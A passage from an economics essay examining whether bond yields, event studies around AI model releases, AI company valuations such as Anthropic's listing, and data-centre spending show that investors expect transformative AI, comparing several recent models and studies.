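Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters far more, because good and bad years don't cancel out if the economy is on a permanently different path. In Andrews and Farboodi's version of the model, the effect of this uncertainty grows in proportion to the length of the bond. If an investor's uncertainty about average growth over the next 30 years has a standard deviation of two percentage points, she will accept a 30-year yield 2.4 percentage points lower than if she were sure of the growth rate. That would offset most of the effect of Cotra's dates.

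That uncertainty lowers the yield only because it includes bad outcomes. If an investor learns that growth might be higher than she thought, and no outcome gets worse, she has less reason to save and demands a higher rate. The yield falls when she also starts to think she might become poorer, because her savings would matter most if she did.

A small chance of hardship can therefore offset the effect of a much larger chance of a boom on interest rates. The table shows the probability of a bad outcome that would cancel out the effect of a 20% chance of extreme riches on the 30-year yield. Ordinary growth is again 2% a year.

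| Bad outcome after 30 years | Chance needed if γ = 1 | Chance needed if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption is no higher than today | 24% | 9% |
| Consumption is half of today's level | 8% | 1.6% |

Chow and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They gave the economy a 20% chance of falling into permanent stagnation by 2053, which they considered unrealistically high, and found that Cotra's dates still added 2.1 points to the 30-year rate, instead of about 3. But stagnation could begin at any time in the 30 years, so the economy often had many years of normal growth first. They also used a γ of 1 and didn't allow living standards to fall. The bottom right corner of the table describes a more worried investor, for whom the interest rate shows almost no sign of the boom.

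Someone who thinks AI might make her rich may well have this kind of worry too, because she could lose her job to the same technology. Her hope and fear would then rise together, and their effects on the yield would cancel out.

### Who gets rich, and who buys the bonds

Much of this depends on whether the people who benefit from AI are the people whose saving sets the interest rate. Chow and colleagues argued that even if only a small Silicon Valley elite got rich, its reluctance to save would still push rates up, because prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

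The second reply is weaker. Trammell and Korinek's models include a case in which output booms while wages fall towards zero. The first reply assumes that the newly rich strongly influence the price of safe bonds, but they may hold mostly shares.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model of AI in which the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while annual growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may miss those gains or see their wages lose value, so they save out of caution even though the economy is booming. If that model is right, a low yield does not rule out 11% growth.

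#### A race to own the machines

People might also save more so that they are wealthy when AI arrives. If machines do all the work and their owners collect the wages, a household's place in the new economy could depend on what it already owns. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this idea. All households begin with equal wealth. When AI arrives, it replaces human workers, growth jumps to 30%, and each household receives AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns.

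In Maresca's model, interest rates rise, even though extra saving would normally lower them. Maresca ran the model with two sets of arrival dates for transformative AI, one based on Cotra's forecast and one on Metaculus.

| Interest rate at the start | Without the race | With the race |
|---|---|---|
| One year, Cotra's dates | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| 30 years, Cotra's dates | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| One year, Metaculus dates | 3.1% | 16.3% |
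| 30 years, Metaculus dates | 5.7% | 12.5% |

This is because machines and other productive capital earn a household its share of AI labour, but bonds don't. So households invest heavily in capital, which lowers its ordinary return, and they will hold bonds only if the interest makes up for the AI labour they give up. The race for wealth should therefore have pushed interest rates in 2022 even higher than Chow and colleagues predicted, which makes that year's low rates harder to explain.

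This result depends heavily on how the model treats bonds. In reality, someone with some warning could sell Treasury bonds and buy shares in an AI company. If bonds counted towards a household's share as machines do, they would have the same strategic value, and their interest rate would fall along with the return on capital. The model's amounts are also implausible. Households start by saving about 80% of economic output, which Maresca concedes is extreme.

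There isn't enough evidence for any of these models to settle which way rates would go. But they show that Chow and colleagues' prediction holds only if the gains from AI are large and also reach the people who buy safe bonds.

### When more income doesn't make money less useful

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Interest rates depend on how much people will value an extra dollar in the future, and that value need not fall when output rises.

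Chow and colleagues discuss two reasons why extra money might stay valuable to people even after they become very rich. First, AI could invent things that people badly want and can't buy today, such as many more years of healthy life, so even a very rich person would have a strong reason to save. Second, people might care mainly about how their spending compares with everyone else's. In that case, if all incomes rose tenfold together, nobody would feel richer, and people would want extra status as much as before.

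Either way, investors could expect explosive growth without demanding higher rates, though the prospect of extinction would still push rates up. The replies only partly answer these objections. Chow and colleagues point out that people don't care *only* about relative income, so rapid growth should still have some effect on rates. That is surely true, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. The past relationship between rates and growth already reflects new goods such as the smartphone, but none comparable to a cure for ageing.

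### Why traders might not correct the price

All this assumes that bond prices reflect what well-informed investors believe. Chow and colleagues defend that assumption with examples from the stock market. After the first hydrogen bomb tests became public in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, even though the use of lithium in the bombs was secret. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, traders seem to have identified the company responsible before any official finding.

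In both cases somebody already knew the facts, but insiders can't trade on what AI will do to the economy in 2050 because nobody knows. Chow and colleagues themselves list testing how well markets forecast over long periods as future work.

They also argue that a large mistake is unlikely because traders could make so much money from it. A trader who thinks yields are too low can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply after yields rise. A fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value for each one-point rise in yields, so it would lose around 60% if yields rose three points. They estimated that a three-point rise in long-term yields would reduce the value of US Treasury bonds by about $1 trillion.

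A trader can collect that money only if other investors change their minds while she can still enjoy the profit. As with betting contracts on AGI, a payout is useless to her if AI kills everyone first and worth little if it makes everyone rich. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet fails this way only if AI arrives very suddenly and markets notice nothing beforehand. Anyone who expects several years of visibly accelerating growth should therefore be willing to bet.

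A trader who borrows bonds to bet that yields will rise might still go broke before they do. She must pay the lender the interest the bonds earn, and if yields fall first, her broker can demand more cash or close the position. A fund manager whose clients review her results every year would find it hard to stick to a losing bet for a decade, even if it was a good one.

Someone who doubts that markets will ever come to share her view could borrow money and spend it instead. Suppose she sees a 50% chance of human extinction within a year and can borrow $10 at no interest. She expects to repay $5 on average, so borrowing would benefit her at any interest rate below 100%. This works even if nobody else changes their mind. But few people can borrow large amounts at close to the government's rate, so even a fairly large number of people who shared her view would struggle to move that rate.

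How much investors who expect transformative AI affect interest rates depends more on their wealth than on their number. Suppose investors who hold a tenth of all wealth see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years, and everyone else sees no chance. If prices reflect the average view weighted by wealth, they imply a probability of 5%, which adds at most 0.17 percentage points to the 30-year yield. Long-term yields can move by that much in a month for reasons unrelated to AI, so a sizeable minority of investors could be trading on extreme expectations without anyone being able to tell from bond yields.

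The bet has done well so far. With 30-year real yields up about 1.6 percentage points since the end of 2022, the kind of bond fund that Chow and colleagues suggested betting against would have lost roughly 30% of its value, before interest. A trader who made this bet because she expected transformative AI could have made a good profit even if government deficits, rather than AI, pushed yields up.

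## How bond prices react to new AI models

Deficits, monetary policy and borrowing for data centres all affect bond yields, so the level of yields alone is weak evidence about AI. An event study measures how yields change around the dates when news about AI arrived. Unrelated news around the same dates should push yields up about as often as down, so averaging over many dates cancels much of its effect.

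Event studies are also less sensitive to model errors. Chow and colleagues' model missed the actual real rate by 1.2 percentage points even before they added AI to it. An error like that hardly affects an event study, which measures the change in rates around the news, because the error is about the same before and after and so cancels out.

An event study, however, measures only surprises. If a new model is exactly as good as investors expected, yields shouldn't move, even if those investors think AI will transform the economy within ten years.

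### Thirty release dates

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined bond yields around major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their sample covers 31 models, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Two came out on the same day, so there are 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025. They chose releases over events such as earnings reports because those events reveal more about one company's profits and less about what AI can do.

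They followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked Treasuries (TIPS) fell too. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yields raises the value of a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds by about 2%.

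Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early access might explain this if rumours reached many more investors, since a handful of testers could hardly move the Treasury market by themselves. The timing is also hard to match, because METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did, compared with the two to three weeks in the data.

The releases also came so close together that their windows overlap. Each window covers 61 trading days, so an average trading day in 2025 fell within about four windows at once. Andrews and Farboodi dealt with this by treating each day's change in yield as a sum:

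change in yield = α_j for each nearby release + other news

Here j is the number of trading days since that release (negative before the release), and α_j is the typical effect of a release at that distance. Adding up α_j from 30 days before to 30 days after gives the total effect. The calculation assumes that every release affects yields in the same way and that the effects add up. This adjustment is sensible, but it can't make up for the shortage of ordinary days without a release nearby.

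### Whether chance could explain the fall

With only 30 dates, a few unrelated events could produce an average fall of this size. Andrews and Farboodi tested for this in two main ways. One was a permutation test, in which they picked random trading days as fake release dates, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and measured the change in yields around them. They did this 5,000 times. If very few of the fake sets produced a change as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

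This test assumes that companies choose their release dates at random within a year, which is probably wrong, because one company's launch can prompt another's. OpenAI, xAI and Google, for example, all released models within a week in November 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore kept the real, clustered release dates in the time-shift test and moved the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The time-shift test assumes instead that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out the eight most recent releases.

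They then sorted the releases by whether forecasters found them impressive. They counted a release as good news about the pace of AI if the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and as bad news if the date moved later. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. These p-values are already adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

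| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Testing two window lengths raises the chance of a false positive. Doubling the smaller p-value from each test corrects for this. For all 30 releases, the corrected p-values are 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, which is fairly weak evidence. For the 17 good-news releases, which impressed forecasters, they are 0.014 and 0.06. The evidence for a real reaction therefore comes mostly from those 17.

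A significant fall in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi ranked all 30 releases by the change in the Metaculus date and again by the change in yields. Over the shorter window, the two rankings matched well, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and a p-value of 0.003 across all the bonds. Over the longer window, the correlation for ten-year TIPS was only 0.22, which chance could easily explain.

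The good-news result survived several other checks, at least in direction:

- Leaving out any one release made little difference. This matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Without certain pairs or trios of releases, yields still fell, but the result was no longer significant.
- Controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news left a significant fall in longer-term yields.
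- The fall in long-term yields was also unusual compared with changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions and big technology conferences.
- Yields fell around good-news releases in each of three periods (up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025), though each contained only a few such releases.

Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia reacted clearly to either group of releases. It would be strange if news about AI moved 20-year government bonds but not Nvidia's shares. Nvidia's price swings so much that the study could have missed a modest reaction, but the lack of a clear one is still a reason for caution about attributing the bond movements to AI news.

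### What changed after 2025

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, covered five companies, including DeepSeek, but only releases from 2023 and 2024. Bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points in its main average, which used 15 dates. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that new models had made investors expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both.

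The blog Marginal Revolution, which quoted the abstract of a later 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi, went too far in answering "No" to its title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Investors who thought AI didn't matter would have had no reason to trade government bonds on news about it.

The 2026 version uses twice as many dates as the first version's main average did, drops DeepSeek and relies much more on the split between good and bad news. Its estimate of the effect is about a quarter smaller. Andrews and Farboodi no longer favour the pessimistic reading, and say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

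### Why the direction was a surprise

Under the standard interest-rate equation, bond yields should rise when a new AI model brings AGI closer, whether investors expect AGI to make them richer or fear it will kill them. Instead, yields fell. They fell most around the releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier, so disappointment with the new models is a poor explanation for the drop.

Andrews and Farboodi calculated what the fall would mean if the equation were right, using the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for lending that begins ten years in the future. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. If the whole fall came from a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, the annual chance of such an outcome fell by 0.098 percentage points. If it all came from lower expected growth in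 consumption, the size of the drop in growth depends on γ, which measures people's dislike of uneven consumption. With γ at 2, expected annual growth fell by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points.

Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered long-term interest rates more than short-term ones. Rates fell by about the same amount at every maturity, so the paper concludes that uncertainty played little part. However, its economic model assumes that uncertainty about growth follows a bell curve, so it would not describe a new fear of one particular disaster well.

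The estimated effect of each release looks small, but thirty releases together would have cut expected growth by 1.47 percentage points a year, enough to lower a forecast of 2% to about 0.5%. The economists' forecasts show no sign of such a collapse. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

Comparing Treasuries with TIPS partly tests whether the reaction was only about extreme outcomes. If humanity dies out or money becomes worthless, a Treasury bond and a TIPS bond that pay out on the same date both lose all their value. A change in the chance of such an outcome therefore moves both prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years and longer. So at least part of the reaction concerned outcomes in which money still has value, and investors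 may have expected lower inflation in those outcomes.

Yields didn't clearly rise after bad news, so an explanation doesn't have to account for a rise. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't actually bad. On another Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around bad-news releases and 1.3 points around good-news ones. Almost all of that movement happened in 2022 and 2023, though, because the forecast was above 95% from then on. Sorting releases into good and bad news is also imprecise, because Metaculus's median date for AGI moves later as time passes without AGI, so a release that surprised nobody could count as bad news.

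### Gains that go to other people

In one group of explanations, good AI news still raises expected growth, but the gains are uneven. In Maresca's 2026 model, buyers of safe bonds miss out on the boom and save more out of caution. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%, while yields on bonds of every maturity fall slightly.

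PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* offers a similar explanation, that workers save more because they fear for their jobs. Between January 2023 and PIMCO's 2026 analysis, the real interest rate for five-year lending starting five years ahead rose by about one percentage point, but on 43 days with major model releases it fell by a total of about one point. PIMCO doesn't report whether this result could be chance, and because it manages bond funds, it has an interest in persuading investors that yields will fall.

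Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes instead that rich people save a larger share of what they have. AI does the work of employees, income moves to the owners of the machines, and their extra savings push down the interest rate. In the long run, that rate is

ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. Doubling the owners' wealth lowers it to 1.3%.

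In the July 2026 version of Caballero's model, the investment boom that builds the machines raises interest rates while it lasts. Rates then fall below their old level only if enough machines are in place when investors' optimism fades. Good AI news should therefore raise short-term real yields and lower very long-term ones. But TIPS yields fell at all maturities around good-news releases, and short-term yields fell most. This pattern fits Maresca's model better, and it counts against Caballero's model as the explanation unless investors thought the boom was nearly over.

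Bond prices don't show who bought the bonds, so a more direct test would be to identify the buyers. If Maresca is right, demand should come from households with few shares or with jobs that AI threatens. If the savings of the rich are responsible, demand should come from people whose AI investments have just gone up in value.

### Safer government debt

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes the US government more likely to repay its debts in full. Tax revenue rises when the economy grows, but spending on programmes such as Medicare depends more on how many people turn 65. When growth slows, spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost revenue.

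They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4% of its market value. If investors took this fully into account, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points, though another passage in the same post puts the fall at about one point. Around the 17 releases they examined, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 points over fifteen days. At 0.7 points of yield for each 0.1 points of growth, the average release raised expected growth by about 0.013 points. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a similar fall in yields implies that expected growth fell by 0.049 points.

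Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that one extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, while one point less would lower it by 87%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, investors who become less certain about growth should pay more for Treasuries, even if their average forecast stays the same. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors see a greater chance of both a boom and a slump.

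All this assumes that Congress doesn't give the extra revenue away. The three economists point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

If government debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year default insurance. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between company and Treasury yields should also have widened. It didn't widen around good-news releases, although AI might have made companies safer too. Inflation can hurt bondholders without a default, but yields also fell on TIPS, which protect against inflation. Safer debt may explain part of the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but probably not most of it.

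### Open and closed models

Almost all the releases in these studies were closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify. Its sample contains 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025. The table shows how many percentage points 30-year yields had moved 10 to 15 trading days after a release.

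| 30-year yield | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

Across all the releases, the average effect was close to zero. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but neither fact explained why yields reacted differently to open and closed models. The reaction also didn't depend on whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later. This seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi's main result, but combining open and closed models could hide the effect of good news, because yields reacted to them in opposite ways. Among closed models alone, yields fell more after good news, though the estimate is extremely imprecise.

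If Björkegren's contrast is real, it counts against the argument about government debt. An open model that raises growth should also raise tax revenue, so by that argument yields should fall after both kinds of release. Explanations based on who gains fit the contrast better. A closed model's profits go mainly to one company and its investors, while an open model lets many firms share in the benefits. If bond buyers expect some of those benefits to reach them, they have less reason to save, which would raise yields. Open models might also raise yields by leading more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI.

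The rise in yields after open releases is the weaker half of the result. In several of Björkegren's checks, chance could explain it, while the difference between open and closed models held up better. Open and closed releases are also hard to separate in time. For example, Björkegren lists the release of OpenAI's closed model o1 on 5 December 2024 and of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 the next day. Yields can't have both risen and fallen over the same few weeks, so the contrast must come from releases that were further apart.

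### From a reaction to a probability

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, but by "transformative" they mean a large and lasting effect on living standards, which is a lower bar than a new industrial revolution. Investors who expected AI to raise growth only from 2% to 2.3% could still change their forecast by 0.05 percentage points after an impressive release. The results are reasonable evidence that investors think AI matters to the whole economy, but much weaker evidence that they expect anything extreme.

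It is also puzzling that the reaction kept happening, because if yields reliably fell around impressive releases, traders would learn to buy bonds beforehand and the pattern would disappear. Either investors were repeatedly surprised in the same direction for three years, or the average fall is partly luck. Releases since the start of 2026 would be a good test, because the original result was not based on them.

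Even a perfect measurement of how yields react wouldn't reveal how likely investors thought an extreme outcome was beforehand. Suppose one investor lowers her yearly chance of such an outcome from 0.2% to 0.1%, and another lowers his from 5% to 4.9%. Both changes have practically the same effect on the yield. Yet the first investor started with a 4% chance of an extreme outcome within 20 years, and the second with a 64% chance.

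The level of interest rates can rule out some estimates of how likely investors thought an extreme outcome was before the releases. If the releases had only lowered the annual chance of such an outcome, the 30 falls would add up to 2.93 percentage points. Unless other news raised that chance between releases, investors in late 2022 must have put it at 2.93% a year or more, which comes to at least 45% over 20 years. Long-term real rates were then only about 1.6%. Without the part due to extreme outcomes, they would have been about −1.3%, so investors would also have had to expect falling incomes or be very afraid of hardship.

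## What share prices and AI investment imply

Shares in AI companies pay more if AI succeeds, so their prices should reflect what investors expect from AI. This also makes their prices harder to interpret than bond prices. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, the price of a safe bond depends only on how much investors value money at a future date, while a share price also depends on how much money they expect the company to make.

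*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists several reasons for a high share price. Investors may expect large profits, accept a low return, value the company's chance to expand into new businesses, or hope to sell to someone more optimistic. Even if they do expect large profits, those are the profits of one company, which can grow enormously while the economy barely changes.

### The profits behind a $2 trillion company

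Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The share price was almost the same on 1 December. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year. That is roughly the 5.05% that ten-year Treasury bonds yielded on 1 December, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026), plus five points for risk. If Anthropic pays its shareholders nothing for ten years, their stake must by then be worth

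$2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $5.2 trillion

If payouts then grow by 4% a year indefinitely, a buyer will pay that much only if the first year's payout is about 6% of the price (10% − 4%), or $311 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) projects US output of about $31.5 trillion for 2026. If output also grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, Anthropic would need profits equal to about 0.7% of US output in 2036.

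| Return investors want | Profits needed in 2036 | Share of US output | Value today if 2036 profits are $311 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $173 billion | 0.4% | $3.6 trillion |
| 10% | $311 billion | 0.7% | $2.0 trillion |
| 12% | $497 billion | 1.1% | $1.3 trillion |

Profits of $311 billion would be more than four times Anthropic's current yearly revenue, and the company would need even higher profits if it sold new shares to help pay for its $895 billion of computing commitments. That is very ambitious for a company that still loses money. But an investor can expect such profits without expecting a new industrial revolution, because they would equal less than 1% of US output and come partly from customers abroad.

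AI companies' profits depend as much on market power as on growth. Anthropic could make $311 billion by keeping 31% of $1 trillion in sales or 10% of $3.1 trillion. With few rivals, it could keep the higher share and make that profit while adding much less to the economy. If competition is fierce, AI could transform the economy while its makers earn almost nothing.

The price also doesn't show how uncertain investors are. An investor who is certain of $311 billion would pay the same as one who sees a 10% chance of $3.1 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing, if both want the same return. The larger figure is almost 7% of projected US output, so only the second investor has a transformative scenario in mind.

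### Why a boom can leave prices unchanged

Raising the required return from 10% to 12% cuts the company's value by more than a third (last column of the table). Investors who expect AI to make them rich should require higher returns, so they will pay less for each dollar of profit even as they forecast more profit.

In the simplest case, the two effects cancel. A company whose payouts grow at a rate g is worth one year's payout divided by r − g, where r is the required return. Without risk, the interest-rate equation gives r = ρ + γg. If γ is 1, then r − g equals ρ, and with ρ at 2% the company is worth 50 times its payout whether growth is 2% or 30%. If γ is 2, the company is worth 25 times its payout at 2% growth and about three times at 30%.

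This applies to a company that grows in line with the economy. AI companies can still be worth more if investors expect them to outgrow other companies, but then their prices reflect expectations of relative success. The S&P 500 traded at about 17 times expected earnings on 1 December, the lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). By this reasoning, the index's multiple is poor evidence for or against an economy-wide boom, whether it is high or, as here, ordinary.

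### AI shares as insurance

Some people may buy AI shares because they fear losing income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that would lose income if AI took over much of the economy. Founders and early investors hold much of the AI business privately, so the household can't buy enough of it to share fully in the gains. Shares in listed AI companies are the best insurance it can get, so it will pay extra for them.

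In Chen's main example, a "singularity" has a small chance of occurring each year. It raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household's spending falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. With risk aversion (γ) at 4, the poorer household values an extra dollar 3.2 times as much as before (0.75⁻⁴), and AI shares pay their higher dividends when the household values money more.

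If the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5%, AI shares cost 15.5 times their dividends and other shares 11.1 times. At 1%, which is about 26% over 30 years, they cost 26.5 and 13.3 times. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the 26.5 for AI shares drops to 20.5, because the shares are valued partly as insurance against a singularity and nobody can collect on it after extinction.

AI agents wrote everything in the paper except its preface and most of an appendix. Chen warns in the preface that one result, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The share prices hold up better, since solving the pricing equations again gives the same 26.5 and 13.3. Changing what happens to the household, with the dividends and the 1% chance left alone, shows how much of the price comes from fear:

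| Household's spending after a singularity | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% (Chen's case) | 26.5 times dividends | 13.3 times |
| Stays the same | 11.8 times | 9.7 times |
| Rises by 50% | 9.1 times | 8.8 times |

A household that sees no chance of a singularity would pay 9.5 times dividends for any share. A household that expects to share in the boom would pay slightly less than that for AI shares.

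Real investors may not think like Chen's household. Rich people own most shares and depend less on wages, so they may not expect to lose a quarter of their spending. Chen points out that the Nasdaq, where technology companies dominate, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that faster earnings growth explains part of this. The model is useful mainly as a warning that high AI share prices could reflect a 1% yearly chance of something bad.

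### Inferring beliefs from spending

Data-centre spending is stronger evidence of what managers expect from AI than a survey answer, because they are risking their companies' money. Wachter and Wachter study Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together made capital investments of $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. For 2027, Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion, or 3.4% of US output, although none of the companies had given formal guidance.

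In the model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors want. If AI becomes twice as productive, the most profitable amount of equipment to own also doubles. The amount of equipment companies are adding therefore shows how much more productive their managers think AI has become.

Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The stock was then worth 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. The $2,452 billion of spending from 2024 to 2027 has to replace one year's wear on the old stock, build the stock up to its new level, and replace three years' wear on the new stock. The sums work if the new stock is

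620 × (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ $1,670 billion

This is 2.7 times the old stock, so managers are acting as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

More than half of the spending only replaces worn-out equipment, so the result depends on how long chips last. If they last six years instead of four, the multiple is 2.3. The 2027 estimate was also made before AI shares fell in the autumn, but even if spending in 2027 drops to half its 2026 level, the multiple is about 2.0.

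AI produced only about 3% of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds just 5.4% to output by 2030, or about 0.75% a year. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected a similar gain from rapid AI progress. Wachter and Wachter get their larger figures by assuming a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Their name for it | Chance | Added to output by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
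|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | Transformative | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | Singularity | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The average gain across the three scenarios is about 26%, and more than half comes from the last row. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance for each jump because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than inferring it from the companies' spending. With a 10% chance of each jump, the average gain would be 8.5%. Even their "singularity" adds less than 7% a year, far below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

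The last column gives a more useful test. Without another jump, investment in the model falls by about 60% from its 2027 level, because companies would only need to replace old equipment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reports that Goldman Sachs's baseline forecast is for yearly AI investment to reach $1.6 trillion in 2031. Goldman counts more companies than the model does, but in the model's terms, anyone who forecasts spending on that scale expects at least one more jump.

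#### Growth after 2030

For later years, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500's dividends were 1.06% of its price. If investors want about 8% a year after inflation, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference. A 4% chance each year that dividends jump 2.7-fold gives average growth of about 6.8% (0.04 × 1.69).

This is the weakest part of the paper. The 1.06% leaves out the cash companies return by buying back shares, and the calculation counts ordinary growth that would happen anyway as AI's contribution. If total payouts are 3% of the price and ordinary growth is 2%, AI has to account for only three percentage points of the return, and the implied chance of a jump falls below 2% a year. The calculation also holds the required return fixed. When the paper lets that return adjust, a claim on everything the economy consumes costs 49.5 times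 a year's consumption with or without booms, so its price provides no information about them.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises the result as average growth rising from 2% to 7%. The 7% rate applies only once AI makes up nearly the whole economy. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to output by 2050, or about 1% a year, with an 80% interval of 5% to 58%. With two further jumps by 2030, the average is 231%, with an interval of 58% to 440%.

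### Spending for fear of losing

Companies may also invest heavily because they are in a race. Wachter and Wachter cite 1980 work by the economists Dasgupta and Stiglitz showing that when the winner takes the whole market, each company invests as if it might win, and together they invest too much.

Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. Amazon's spending then implies a 2.0-fold productivity jump, Meta's 2.5, Alphabet's 3.1, Microsoft's 3.6 and Oracle's 6.1. Although these jumps are large, this response doesn't answer the objection. If five equal companies share a market that isn't growing and each expects to end up with 54% of it, each will want 2.7 times as much equipment even without any improvement in AI, though at least four of them will be wrong about their future share.

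A company can even invest without expecting to gain anything. If its business is worth $2 trillion and it sees a 10% chance that a rival's AI will destroy that business, it makes sense to spend up to $200 billion to remove the threat. This spending would look like optimism about AI but would be insurance, much like the share purchases in Chen's model.

Investment made in hope of a future jump can also look like a response to one that has already happened. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of a boom next year makes companies want 78% more equipment before anything has changed. They treat the spending up to 2027 as a response to past progress alone, but acknowledge that their figure of 2.7 would be lower if companies did some of that spending in anticipation of a future jump.

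Or managers could be mistaken, as they were about fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Telecoms investment peaked then at about 1.5% of US output, compared with 2.4% for AI in 2026. Wachter and Wachter note that managers could also invest too little, if they are cautious or their company is protecting a monopoly.

Evidence from a wider group of companies has similar limits. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured the exposure of companies' share prices to AI in September 2025, then tracked the companies' investment over the next three quarters. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher invested about 9.6% more. Managers and shareholders therefore seem to agree on which companies AI will affect, but that reveals little about how much growth either group expects.

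### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

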